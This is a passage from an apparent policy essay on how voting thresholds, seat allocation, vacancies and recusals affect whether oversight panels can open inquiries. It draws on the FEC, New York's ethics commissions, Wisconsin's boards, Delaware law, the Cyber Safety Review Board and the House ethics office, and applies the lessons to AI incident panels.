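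Counting ties also leaves out the bargains that commissioners strike to avoid them. A member who wants a full investigation may settle for a narrow one, or for a small penalty, because nothing more will get a fourth vote. The Commission records such a case as an agreement. Total penalties in enforcement cases fell from more than $5.5 million in 2006 to about $595,000 in 2016. The drop is consistent with this kind of bargaining, although a different mix of cases could also have lowered the total.

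### The case for requiring four votes

Goodman defended the tied votes. "Congress set this place up to gridlock," he told the *New York Times*, adding that the agency was working as Congress intended. The usual argument for an even split is that it keeps a party from investigating its rivals at will. That argument is stronger here because the Commission has sole authority over civil enforcement of federal campaign-finance law.

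Republican commissioners also argued that the ties were unrepresentative. In September 2016 they gave NBC News an analysis of the 394 votes the Commission had certified so far that year. They said that a bipartisan majority had agreed in 86% of the votes and that 78% were unanimous.

Ravel replied that routine business inflated those numbers. The 394 votes included 20 to approve the minutes of earlier meetings, dozens on personnel matters such as promotions and salaries, and more than 50 on a program that imposes preset fines for late reports. Her objection is sound, but it explains only part of the gap. About 55 of the 394 votes, or 14%, lacked bipartisan agreement. Excluding the 20 votes on minutes, 50 on fines and about 50 on personnel would raise that share to about 20%, assuming all the excluded votes had bipartisan agreement. This is still well below her 30%. The two sides also counted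 different votes, with the Republicans using all votes taken in 2016 and Ravel using votes from any year in cases that closed in 2016.

Ravel's own account partly supports the defense. She told WNYC Studios that in her first year she voted with the Republicans on 20 of 25 enforcement matters. Most of these matters, then, did not divide the Commission, although she may have accepted weaker outcomes in some of them to get four votes.

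The sharper dispute is about what the three Republicans were protecting. In a 2022 statement quoted by Moore, Weintraub said that whenever the Commission split over its counsel's recommendation to proceed, the Republicans voted no. That looks like a party protecting its supporters, and many of the blocked cases involved groups that supported Republicans. One concerned Murray Energy, a coal company accused of pressuring its employees to donate to Republican candidates.

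But Republican commissioners also voted against investigating a Hawaii public workers' union accused of firing two employees who would not campaign for a Democratic candidate for Congress. Several other complaints alleged that companies had hidden the source of donations. All of them stalled, including one about money for a group supporting Barack Obama. The votes fit a general opposition to the law's reach at least as well as they fit party loyalty. Giving the parties equal seats on a panel does not balance its members' views about whether to investigate. If one side is skeptical of enforcement itself, an even split lets it block inquiries into people from either party.

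### What happens to a tie in court

Congress expected some complaints to stall and allowed complainants to sue the Commission in federal court if it dismisses a complaint or fails to act on one within 120 days. The judge can declare the dismissal or delay "contrary to law" and give the Commission 30 days to comply. If it does not, the complainant can sue the accused directly. Campaign Legal Center Action (2024), an advocacy group that has brought several of these cases, argues that Congress deliberately included this review to counterbalance a structure likely to deadlock.

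A tie creates an awkward problem for the judge, who has to review the agency's reasons when the agency had no majority and so gave none. The D.C. Circuit worked out its answer in three decisions:

- In 1987 it said that it could not tell whether "reason or caprice" had led three commissioners to reject their counsel's advice.
- In 1988 it required commissioners who block a recommended case to explain themselves in writing.
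- In 1992 it held that courts must defer to that explanation, because the three who voted no were the "controlling group."

When the commission splits 3–3 on whether to investigate, courts treat the views of the three members who voted no as the agency's. This has some logic, since their votes decided the outcome. Moore objects that the rule confuses two votes. The three members defeated the motion to investigate, but they needed a fourth vote to dismiss the case. The rule still gives their interpretation of the law the deference that courts usually give to a majority's.

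Courts did not always uphold these dismissals, even under deferential review. In the American Action Network case, a district judge ruled in 2016 that the dismissal was contrary to law and that the Republicans' view of the group's advertisements "blinks reality." The Commission tied and dismissed the complaint again, with Ravel dissenting. In March 2018 the judge rejected its new reasons too.

Later in 2018, the D.C. Circuit made such challenges much harder to win. In the case of the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, the commissioners who voted no had written that the case "did not warrant the further use of Commission resources." The court treated this as prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to decide which violations are worth pursuing, and held that courts could not review it. In 2021 it extended the rule to a case about a group called New Models, in which two Republican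 commissioners had published 32 pages of legal and factual analysis and mentioned prosecutorial discretion only in the last sentence. The court held that this mention was enough to prevent review of the whole decision.

In *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC*, the full court declined to rehear the New Models case. Judge Rao, joined by three colleagues, wrote that the choice not to prosecute belongs to the executive branch. Judge Millett dissented. She had already warned that the rule "opens the door to the dangerously easy evasion of judicial review," a passage that CREW (2021) quoted in its petition for rehearing. Rao's argument would be stronger if a majority of the Commission had made the choice, because three commissioners, unlike an ordinary prosecutor who drops a case, have no authority to bring one.

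The rule has applied to very large cases. Republican commissioners cited prosecutorial discretion when they blocked a complaint alleging a $781 million violation by Donald Trump's campaign organizations. Weintraub called the alleged violation potentially the largest in the Commission's history. A panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal.

In January 2024, a panel again found a dismissal unreviewable, this time of a complaint about Senator Rick Scott and a group that supported him (Rao and Pillard, 2024). The full court vacated that judgment in October 2024 (Noti, McAllen and colleagues, 2024, *Appellant's En Banc Brief*) and reheard the case on February 25, 2025. Several judges sounded skeptical of the precedent, according to a press report reposted by End Citizens United, the group that brought the case. Others asked whether the group had any right to sue.

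### Keeping tied cases open

In 2018 Weintraub used the four-vote rule, which had been blocking enforcement, to allow a private lawsuit. The Commission was down to four members, so every motion that required four votes needed hers. When the court sent the American Action Network case back for the second time, with a deadline of April 19, she let the deadline pass. CREW could then sue the group directly, and it did.

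Moore, who helped develop the tactic, explains how it later became a general strategy known as Project Ripcord. After a tied vote on whether to investigate, commissioners who favored enforcement refused to supply the fourth vote for dismissal, so the case stayed open and confidential. Once 120 days had passed since the complaint, the complainant could sue the Commission for failing to act. The same commissioners then refused to supply the fourth vote needed to defend the suit, so nobody appeared in court for the Commission and it lost by default. The judge ordered it to act within 30 days. If the Commission tied again, the complainant could sue the accused.

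Keeping the case open also meant that the courts' doctrine on tie votes did not apply. Without a dismissal, written explanations from the members who voted no had no legal weight, so those members could not end the case by citing prosecutorial discretion. Moore adds that the five-year time limit for suing starts again when the Commission misses the court's deadline, however long the complaint has been pending.

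Giffords, a gun-safety organization, took this legal route against affiliates of the National Rifle Association (NRA). It sued the Commission in 2019 for failing to act on its complaints about the NRA's campaign spending, and won the right to sue the affiliates. Years later the NRA tried to overturn that judgment, but in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled against it because the NRA had not been a party to the case against the Commission, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026).

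The tactic has serious drawbacks. It replaces a bipartisan decision to investigate with a decision by a private group, which may be a political opponent of the accused. The Commission loses the first lawsuit without presenting a defense, and confidentiality can keep the judge from learning that the commissioners voted. Meanwhile, the complaint against the accused remains unresolved. Supporters can answer that a judge still has to decide whether anyone broke the law, which is more scrutiny than a 3–3 dismissal provides.

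It also makes ties harder to count, because Ravel's method covers only closed cases and so misses any that tied and stayed open. A fall in the published deadlock rate during those years could mean that commissioners were agreeing more, or that they had stopped closing the cases that divided them. Moore says that changes in the Commission's membership had put the strategy on hold by 2025.

### A commission too small to vote

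Because the threshold is fixed at four votes, the Commission also cannot open any inquiry when it has fewer than four members. Its membership fell below four twice between August 2019 and December 2020, and again in 2025. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) describes the 2025 departures. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January to work for Vice President JD Vance. President Trump removed Weintraub weeks later, which she said was illegal. Allen Dickerson, another Republican, had left by the end of April, and three members remained. A third Republican, Trey Trainor, resigned in October, leaving two Democrats.

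The Commission's staff can still publish campaign reports and accept complaints, but nobody can vote to investigate those complaints. The Commission has not resolved an enforcement case or approved a new penalty since May 2025. In the year before that, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year.

Vacancies can stop every inquiry without anyone voting no, and the stalled complaints involve both parties. One alleges that Trump illegally controls MAGA Inc., a political fund that can raise unlimited donations, which the fund denies. Another accuses Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, of misusing campaign money. Trump removed a member of the body that would have to investigate the complaint about him. That does not show that he meant to disable it, since two of the three members whose departures left the Commission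 without a quorum resigned, and he nominated two Republicans in February 2026.

The Senate took nine months to hold a hearing on the nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. After Democrats won control of the next Senate in November, former Republican commissioners urged the majority leader to act, warning that Democrats could otherwise block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). On December 1, the Senate Rules Committee advanced both nominations on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The nominees still needed a vote of the full Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats.

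Confirmation would give the Commission two Republicans and two Democrats. It could open cases again, but only by unanimous vote, so any one commissioner could block an inquiry. By then, nearly a third of the cases in its backlog were approaching the five-year limit for bringing them.

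## Choosing who sits and who must step aside

The Federal Election Commission lost its power to open cases because too many of its seats were empty, and filling two of them would only restore an even split. The designer of a new panel can avoid both problems by deciding, before the first complaint arrives, how many seats the panel has, which groups hold them, who appoints the members, and who replaces a member with a conflict of interest.

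### Seats and sides

If a panel has *n* members and needs *q* votes to open an inquiry, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block one. To prevent a single group from doing so, no group should hold more than *n* − *q* seats. For the Federal Election Commission, that would mean a limit of two seats per party instead of three.

The table compares four ways of filling the seats, assuming that everyone votes.

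| Who holds the seats | Votes needed to open | Blocking group | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides with three seats each | 4 of 6 | 3 | Either side alone |
| Two sides with three seats each, and a neutral chair | 4 of 7 | 4 | Either side, if the chair joins it |
| Three groups, capped at three seats each | 5 of 9 | 5 | No group alone |
| Seven members with no tie to either side | 4 of 7 | 4 | Any four members |

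A neutral chair decides every vote on which the two sides disagree, so both sides will fight over who gets the job. A side that can appoint the chair has four seats in practice. If the two sides must agree on a chair, either can reject every candidate, and until they agree the panel is split 3–3 and needs four votes to open an inquiry. One remedy is a deadline after which an outsider whom neither side controls appoints the chair.

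A cap on each group's seats works only if the groups are separate in practice. An AI incident panel might give three seats each to AI companies, government agencies and independent researchers. If the researchers depend on company grants and vote with the companies, one side holds six of the nine seats and can open or block any inquiry.

Choosing only members with no tie to either side avoids this problem but can leave a panel short of expertise. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made this point at a Senate hearing on a federal board that investigated computer security failures. He said that a board whose members had no potential conflicts would be so disconnected from the systems it examined that its work would be "nearly meaningless" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, hearing transcript, 2024). AI incident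 panels face the same difficulty because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the few companies that build them.

### How two of 14 members could protect a governor

New York's Joint Commission on Public Ethics (JCOPE) policed state officials and lobbyists until 2022. Of its 14 members, the governor and lieutenant governor appointed six, the majority leaders of the two legislative houses three each, and the minority leaders one each, according to Liebman (2022), in *Explaining the Ethics Commission Reform Act of 2022*. At least three of the governor's six had to come from the other major party.

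Opening a full investigation took eight votes, a simple majority of the 14 seats, and at least two of the eight had to come from the target's own side. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2021), a bill to repeal the two-vote condition, reproduces its wording. If the target was a governor from a major party, the two votes had to come from members of that party whom the governor's office had appointed.

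At most three members could meet that description. If all three seats were full, any two of those members could block an investigation of the governor by withholding their votes, even if all 12 members outside this group wanted one. If one of the three seats were empty, either of the remaining two members could block it alone. Without the condition, it would have taken seven members to block an investigation.

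The same reasoning applies to other targets. If a side has *m* members on the panel and at least *k* of them must vote yes, then *m* − *k* + 1 of them can block an inquiry. The legislators' row below uses the seats from when JCOPE began. Republicans then led the state Senate and Democrats led the Assembly, so each party's leaders appointed four members.

| Person under investigation | Members on the target's own side | Yes votes needed from them | How many of them could block |
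|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, or a direct appointee from the governor's party | At most 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Legislator from a major party | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Most other state officers and employees | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Liebman says the condition was ostensibly meant to prevent political witch hunts against members of a minority party. That is a reasonable aim, but the condition most strongly protected the state's most powerful official, who already appointed six members.

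In May 2021 the commission voted on a subpoena in a matter involving the governor, Andrew Cuomo. The motion failed, although seven members voted for it and six against. BTPM (2021) reported that none of the governor's appointees voted yes, so all seven yes votes came from legislative leaders' appointees.

The motion did not meet the own-side condition, and its seven votes were one short of the required eight. With the condition in place, an eighth vote from another legislative appointee would not have been enough. The 2021 bill would have removed the condition but kept the eight-vote threshold, so the motion would still have failed.

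Replacing the appointees seems to have made a difference even before the rules changed. In January 2019, JCOPE had declined in a closed session to investigate Joseph Percoco, a longtime friend and top aide of Cuomo. Federal prosecutors had won a corruption conviction against Percoco, although the US Supreme Court ruled in his favor in 2023. Someone leaked the confidential vote, and Newsday reported that the commission rejected a motion to ask the state attorney general to open a criminal investigation of the leak.

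Cuomo resigned in August 2021, and his successor, Kathy Hochul, began replacing his appointees. In mid-September the commission voted 11–1 to refer the leak for investigation. A few weeks later it also voted to investigate its own approval of Cuomo's book deal, according to WAMC's *JCOPE votes to investigate itself over Cuomo book deal approval* (2021). The voting rules had not changed. New members may explain the difference, but members whom Cuomo had not appointed also had less to fear from him once he had left office.

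For a company's incident panel, the equivalent of JCOPE's condition would be a rule that opening an inquiry into the company requires votes from the company's own appointees. A designer might offer this rule as reassurance that outsiders will not act recklessly, but it would also let a few of those appointees block an inquiry that everyone else on the panel wanted.

### What New York changed in 2022

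JCOPE's successor, the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government, has 11 members. The governor nominates three, each of the two majority leaders nominates two, and the two minority leaders, the attorney general and the comptroller nominate one each. A committee of law school deans can reject any nominee.

New York's current law no longer includes the own-side condition. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Commission on ethics and lobbying in government*, requires a majority of all the commission's seats, including vacant ones, for the commission to act. A motion therefore needs six votes. When all 11 members can vote, six must withhold their votes to block it, so the governor's three nominees cannot block a motion alone.

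However, the limits apply to each nominating official, and officials from the same party may have similar interests. In 2022 the governor, both majority leaders, the attorney general and the comptroller were all Democrats, and together they nominated nine of the 11 members. The deans' review is supposed to screen out nominees who would act as loyalists, but Liebman notes that law schools are not fully independent either. Public law schools rely on state budgets, and many of the universities that run private ones pay lobbyists to deal with the officials who make the nominations.

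A more important change is that the staff can open an investigation without a vote. When they find "specific and credible evidence" of a violation, they can turn a preliminary review into an investigation and must notify the person concerned. According to a lower-court opinion on the new commission, available on FindLaw, the commissioners appoint an executive director, who investigates with the staff. The staff then report their findings, including evidence that tends to disprove the allegation, and the commissioners vote on whether to hold a hearing.

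By the time commissioners vote, the evidence has already been collected, but they have some control over how much the staff can collect. A majority hires the executive director and can remove the director for cause. The director can issue subpoenas only if a majority has delegated that power, so a commission that withholds it could leave the staff with an open investigation and no way to compel documents.

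The new design also faced a constitutional challenge from Cuomo, whose $5 million book deal the commission was investigating. He argued that the legislature had taken too much power from the governor. New York's highest court upheld the commission 4–3 in February 2025. The court wrote that the law "goes very near the line of what is constitutionally permissible," according to Courthouse News' *New York ethics watchdog deemed constitutional via split ruling in Cuomo case* (2025). A government that wants a panel to be independent of its chief executive may face the same objection. A company setting up a panel by contract would avoid this constitutional problem, though it would have to bind its own executives and directors.

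### Wisconsin's retired judges

Wisconsin moved in the opposite direction, from neutral members to an even party split. In 2008 it replaced its elections and ethics boards with the Government Accountability Board. According to Sinclair's *Wisconsin Government Accountability Board* (2015), the change followed a scandal involving legislative staff and a series of partisan rulings by the old elections board.

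The new board's six members were former judges. Under a law published by the Wisconsin Legislature, the governor nominated them and two-thirds of the senators voting had to consent. Neither party had seats of its own, but a party with less than two-thirds of the Senate needed some support from the other party to fill a seat.

Neutral members did not protect the board from partisan attack. Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of the state Assembly, called it "an instrument for partisan witch hunts." State and Federal Communications reported that a state audit of how the board handled complaints found no significant problems and suggested two minor changes. The audit is better evidence than either side's rhetoric, but it does not show whether the board chose the right people to investigate.

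Republicans abolished the board anyway. An elections commission and an ethics commission replaced it on June 30, 2016, according to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *About the Ethics Commission*. The ethics commission has six members, and WPR reported that Republicans and Democrats choose equal numbers of them. Gary Hebl, a Democratic legislator, had predicted in The Badger Herald that with an even-numbered body "everything is going to be a deadlock."

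In its first year, from July 2016 through June 2017, the new ethics commission received 39 complaints and opened one investigation. FOX6's *New Ethics Commission conducts just 1 investigation* (2017) described this as a much slower pace than the old board's, but a reliable figure for the old board is hard to find. WXPR's *Wisconsin Ethics Commission Likened To Wild West* (2017) reported that the board had handled 39 investigations the year before. That is also the number of complaints the new commission received, so the station may have confused the two figures.

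Even a correct figure would need adjusting, because the old board handled elections as well as ethics, and the state had loosened its campaign-finance law, which left fewer violations to investigate. The commission's administrator, Brian Bell, told the Associated Press (2017) that conclusions from the number of enforcement actions "could be quite misleading," partly because elections generate complaints. The timing of elections does little to explain the low count, since the commission's first year included the November 2016 election.

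The single investigation is consistent with Hebl's prediction but cannot confirm it, because the commission could have either dismissed weak complaints unanimously or tied on strong ones. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's summary, the 2015 bill that created the commissions required them to report the number of investigations each year. A better rule would also require them to report how many votes to open an investigation failed and how those votes split.

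The membership rules of Wisconsin's old board kept either party from controlling it from within, but they could not stop the legislature from abolishing it. An AI company could likewise abolish an incident panel that depends on the company for its mandate and budget.

### What a recusal does to the vote

When the threshold stays fixed, each recusal makes an inquiry harder to open because fewer members are needed to block it. The table shows the size of this blocking group on a six-seat panel under three rules. The first always requires four votes. The second requires a majority of the members still able to vote. The third also requires four votes, but an alternate takes each recused member's seat.

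| Members recused | Four votes always needed | Majority of those able to vote | Alternates sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Three | No inquiry can open | 2 | 3 |

Vacancies have the same effect, but they can last for years and affect every case.

Suppose a panel has three company members and three public members, and the public members all want to investigate the company. They need one company vote to reach the four required to open an inquiry. If each company member independently has a 30% chance of voting yes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If one company member is recused, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. With two recusals it is 30%, and with three the inquiry cannot open.

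These figures apply if the recused member might have voted yes. But a member with a serious conflict might have been certain to vote no, in which case the true chance was already 51% before the recusal and stayed there afterward. Replacing that member with an open-minded alternate would raise it to 66%. Recusal without a replacement therefore removes the conflicted member's influence over colleagues but still has the same effect as that member's vote against.

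The fixed threshold also creates an incentive to challenge members on the other side. If one public member has to withdraw, the remaining two need two of the three company votes, and the chance of opening an inquiry falls from 66% to about 22%. A company could gain more from disqualifying one member who is determined to investigate than from keeping one of its own people on the panel.

Lowering the threshold to a majority of those able to vote solves part of this problem but creates another. When one company member withdraws, three of the five remaining members can open an inquiry, so the public side can do it without any company support. A company that insisted on an even split to prevent this would then have good reason to deny that its members had conflicts. Alternates avoid both problems because they preserve the balance and the number of votes. The panel should name them from the same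 group as the members they might replace, and before any complaint arrives, so that the appointing side can't choose one to suit the case.

Someone also has to decide disputed recusals. New York requires commissioners to disclose their relationships with the complainant and the person under investigation. If a member with a substantial conflict refuses to withdraw, the others can remove that member from the case by majority vote and must state the reason in their determination. This procedure suits an 11-member commission better than an evenly split one, which needs an outside person to rule on conflicts because the conflicted member's side could tie the recusal vote as well as the vote to open an inquiry.

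New York's law does not provide alternates for recused members, and a motion still needs six votes. If three of the eight members not nominated by the governor recused themselves, the governor's three nominees could block any motion. But because the staff can open investigations themselves, a block would mostly affect what happens after the evidence is gathered. The law also requires vacancies to be filled within 30 days. That deadline is useful, although the officials who nominate replacements might prefer a weaker commission.

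### When half the board has a conflict

Delaware corporate law has rules for boards with too many conflicted members to judge a case. When directors harm a company, the right to sue them usually belongs to the company, and its board decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must normally first ask the board to do so, which lawyers call making a demand.

The shareholder can skip the demand if at least half the directors could not consider it impartially. In *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court set out three questions to ask about each director:

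- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

A yes to any of the three questions counts against that director. If the court finds this true of at least half the board, the shareholder need not make a demand.

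Delaware lets a shareholder bypass the board when at least half of its directors are conflicted. The threshold is half rather than a majority, which makes sense because half the board is enough to block a lawsuit. If a board of ten decides by a majority of all its members, six votes are needed to sue, so five directors can prevent it. On a board of nine, five votes are needed, and five directors can prevent it, which is also the smallest whole number that is at least half of nine. Under a majority rule, the smallest group that can block a lawsuit is always the smallest group that makes up at least half the board.

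An incident panel could adopt the same principle with its own threshold. If there were enough conflicted members to block an inquiry, the decision to open one would pass to someone else, such as a standing outside investigator. On a six-seat panel that needs four votes to open an inquiry, that would take three conflicted members. The panel would still need alternates for cases with one or two.

The Delaware rule is kept from being too easy to use because a judge, rather than the directors themselves, decides whether they are independent, and because the shareholder must plead specific facts about individual directors rather than just assert that they are friends. An outside body that took over a panel's decisions about opening inquiries would need a similar standard, or complainants would allege conflicts in every case. The Delaware rule also removes only one obstacle to a lawsuit, and the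 shareholder still has to prove the claim.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal board that Herr was discussing, was more like an AI incident panel than any legislative ethics committee is. President Biden created it by executive order in May 2021, after hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to get into government agencies. It investigated major security failures and recommended ways to prevent them, but it could not punish anyone or compel evidence.

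By January 2024 it had seven federal members, from bodies including the Justice Department, the National Security Agency and the FBI, and seven from industry, including people from Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon. All kept their regular jobs. The White House budget office could send another representative when an incident affected civilian federal systems. Both groups had reasons to avoid certain subjects, though they were not rivals as political parties are. Federal members might have to criticize their own agencies, and industry members their employers or customers.

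Industry members also had a reason to favor some investigations, because a damaging report on a competitor could bring their employers business. At the Senate hearing, Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, compared the Cyber Safety Review Board with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. If that agency worked like the Cyber Safety Review Board, she said, its investigators would be the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer. John Miller, of a trade association for technology companies, told the senators that the association's members were divided. Some valued security companies' insight into the threats, and others feared that a handful of companies would bring a competitive bias to the Board.

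In August 2023, the Board announced a review of cloud security and of an intrusion into Microsoft's systems that had exposed senior officials' email. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive who served on the Board, recused herself. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, a policy brief published by the Atlantic Council, describes this review as the first with voluntary recusals. Her withdrawal made sense because Google competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, but it left the Board without a member who knew how such systems work. Herr suggested keeping a list of people with similar expertise who could replace recused members, which would extend the alternate system to cover knowledge as well as votes.

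In its April 2024 report on Microsoft, the Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and the company's security culture inadequate. A panel with industry members can evidently reach a harsh finding about a powerful company, at least when an obvious competitor steps aside. The report offers little evidence about which incidents such a panel would choose to investigate.

The Board's choices of what to review were harder to understand than its findings. Under the executive order, it convened when the President or the Secretary of Homeland Security wanted it to, or when the government formed a group to coordinate its response to a major incident. The Board never reviewed SolarWinds, although the order specifically called for that review. Its first report covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and its second covered a criminal group called Lapsus$. Some experts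 questioned the choice of Lapsus$ because the industry already knew the group well.

Rob Silvers, a Homeland Security official, said the White House and the department had jointly decided that Log4j was a better use of the Board's time. Outsiders suspected that SolarWinds was passed over because a review might have embarrassed the government, or because the Board might have failed to get evidence without subpoenas. Nobody has shown which explanation is right, but under any of them, no side had to block an opening vote, because the officials who could convene the Board also answered for some of the agencies it would have examined.

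In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security drafted legislation to make the Board permanent. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, published the draft as *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. It provided for up to 20 members, all appointed by the Secretary. The numbers of federal and non-federal members could differ by no more than one. The President, the Secretary, or two-thirds of the members could convene the Board.

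Letting two-thirds of the members open a review would have given the Board only a little independence. With 20 members, a review would need 14 votes, so any seven members could block it. The ten federal members could easily block a review of a government failure, and the ten industry members could do the same for an industry practice. Neither group could stop a review that the President or Secretary wanted. The Board would therefore have been likely to leave unreviewed a failure that embarrassed the administration, as SolarWinds might have. The draft also dropped the automatic review after a major coordinated response and left that decision to the Secretary.

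The draft's conflict rules were also uneven. Non-federal members could not take part in matters in which their employers had a financial interest, but for federal members whose own agencies were involved, the draft relied on a general conflict-management system that the Secretary would set up. The draft also left unclear whether recused members still counted toward the two-thirds. If five of the 20 members withdrew, two of the remaining 15 could block if the threshold stayed at 14, but it would take six to block if the threshold fell to two-thirds of those remaining.

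The draft treated subpoenas differently. Only federal members could vote on them, and two-thirds of those voting had to agree. This would have kept companies from using the Board to get a competitor's documents. Wheeler had argued that the Board should not have subpoena power with its existing membership. If industry members used it, that could look anticompetitive, and if officials did, it could look like backdoor regulation. She wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators, which would have subpoena power.

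In his written testimony, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, Herr (2024) proposed a compromise in which half the members would work full-time for the Board and half would keep outside jobs. A full-time chair, appointed by the President, could break ties. With five full-time members, five part-time members and a separate chair, the full-time members and the chair would have six of the 11 votes. That would be enough to open an inquiry under a majority rule, even if every part-time member objected or withdrew, but not under a two-thirds rule, which needs eight. The arrangement also depends heavily on the chair, who may be reluctant to cast the deciding vote for a review of the appointing President's own administration.

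Congress had not enacted any of this by January 2025, when the new Trump administration dismissed all members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Board. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies. The dismissal stopped that inquiry without a vote, a recusal or a finding that anyone had a conflict. Bills introduced in 2026 would create a new board. New York's ethics commissioners have more protection, because they serve four-year terms and the commission itself can remove a member only for listed causes, such as misconduct or substantial neglect of duty.

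## Setting the number of votes needed to open an inquiry

The number of votes needed to open an inquiry matters only for cases that reach the panel. Members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, could not start a review themselves. Whoever designs a panel therefore has to decide who can bring it a case, as well as how many members must agree to take the case up.

### Who can bring a case

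The US House ethics committee accepts an outsider's complaint only if a member certifies it, but the separate Office of Congressional Ethics, which the House created in 2008, takes information from anyone. Straus, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, describes its procedures in *House Office of Congressional Ethics* (2024). People who submit an allegation must give their names, set out the facts and acknowledge in writing that the federal law against false statements applies to them. Staff also look for possible cases in the press, and they or any board member can put information before the board.

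A submission does not guarantee a board vote. The Office of Congressional Conduct, as the office is now called, warns on its website that a submission does not automatically lead to an investigation and that only the board can decide to open one. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the office received about 11,900 communications from the public and opened 11 reviews. Many of those communications were only requests for information, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from these figures. The office's quarterly reports also omit cases that one board member wanted to open but no other member supported.

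The right to submit information is thus weaker than the right to a decision. A panel could close part of this gap by letting any member demand a recorded vote on a complaint. The vote would take a few minutes of a meeting. A chair could no longer end a case by leaving it off the agenda, though opening an inquiry would still require enough votes.

### Letting a minority start and a majority decide

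Most debate about voting thresholds concerns rules that require more than a simple majority. In *Submajority Rules*, Vermeule defends rules that require less than a majority, so that a minority can change the status quo. Several of his examples come from Congress, where one-fifth of the members present can force a roll-call vote and the minority on a House committee can call witnesses at a hearing. These rules let the minority make the majority vote in public or hear unwelcome testimony, but they don't let it win the underlying dispute.

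Vermeule's main claim is that such rules let a minority force a majority to account for itself publicly, which benefits the whole institution. The rules suit the decision to open an inquiry particularly well, because wrongly refusing an inquiry is harder to correct than wrongly opening one. If a majority still controls findings and penalties, a minority that starts a weak case can make the institution spend time and money on an inquiry but cannot convict anyone.

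A majority can undo a minority's decision. If three members open an inquiry on Monday, the other four could close it on Tuesday. Vermeule answers that other rules and customs can protect the minority's decision, or that an institution can reserve minority powers for decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as releasing information to the public.

An inquiry becomes harder to reverse as it goes on. On the first day, closing it has almost no consequences for the majority. After investigators have interviewed witnesses for a month, the majority can still stop the work, but the interviews exist and several people know what is in them. A panel with a low threshold for opening inquiries therefore also needs a rule on closing them. It could bar the majority from ending an inquiry during the first 60 days, for example, or require the members who vote to close it to publish their reasons.

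The US Supreme Court relies on custom for this protection. Under its "rule of four", four of the nine justices can put a case on the docket and ordinarily ensure full written briefs and oral argument. *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025), a book chapter on American constitutional practice, points out that five justices can still dismiss any such case at any time, even if the other four object. The rule works because five justices who would have refused a case usually let it go ahead. Judges who serve together for decades have reason to respect this custom, since each may need it later. A new panel has no customs, so its charter would have to spell out the protection.

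Article 44 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, obliges the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry when a quarter of its members call for one. A governing majority cannot vote the inquiry down, although it can outvote the minority on what the committee concludes. The weakness of a fixed share is that a coalition with more than three-quarters of the seats leaves the opposition too small to force an inquiry, just when it has the fewest other ways to check the government.

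Neither the Supreme Court nor a parliament is much like an incident panel. When the Court takes a case, nobody comes under new suspicion, because the parties are already in litigation. A parliamentary inquiry is openly political, and everyone expects the opposition to want one. Still, their rules suggest a range to consider for a panel of six, from two votes under the parliamentary rule (a quarter of the members, rounded up) to three under the Court's (four-ninths, rounded up).

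### The House's separate ethics office

The House's separate office needs few votes to open an inquiry, but they must come from both sides. When full, its board has six members and at least two alternates. The Speaker and the minority leader each appoint three members and one alternate. Current members of Congress, federal employees and lobbyists cannot serve, and board members must promise not to run for Congress until at least three years after they leave.

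A case goes through two stages before the office refers it to the House ethics committee. The votes needed at each step, as Straus describes them, are unusual:

| Decision | Votes needed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Open a preliminary review | 2, one from each leader's appointees | None set |
| Move to a second-phase review | Any 3 | 30 days from opening |
| End a preliminary review early | 4 | At any point in that review |
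| Extend a second-phase review by 14 days | 4 | Within the 45 days that phase normally lasts |

The 30-day and 45-day periods can last longer when the House is rarely in session. The standard of evidence also rises, from a reasonable basis for believing the allegation to probable cause. The review stops if the board has not voted to continue it by the end of the first period.

The House office's rule requires only two of six votes to open an inquiry, but one must come from each leader's appointees, so either side can block an opening if all three of its members refuse. Three members from the same side can also block an inquiry on a 3–3 panel that needs four votes. But if one of them breaks ranks to support opening a case, the four-vote rule still requires yes votes from all three members on the other side, while the House office's rule requires only one.

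Once a review is open, any three members can move it to the second phase, so one leader's appointees no longer need a vote from the other side. Ending the review early takes at least one vote from each side. After the second phase, the board sends the committee a report that recommends further review or dismissal. If the board ties, it still sends the case and marks it unresolved, according to the Office of Congressional Conduct's *Third Quarter 2025 Report* (2025).

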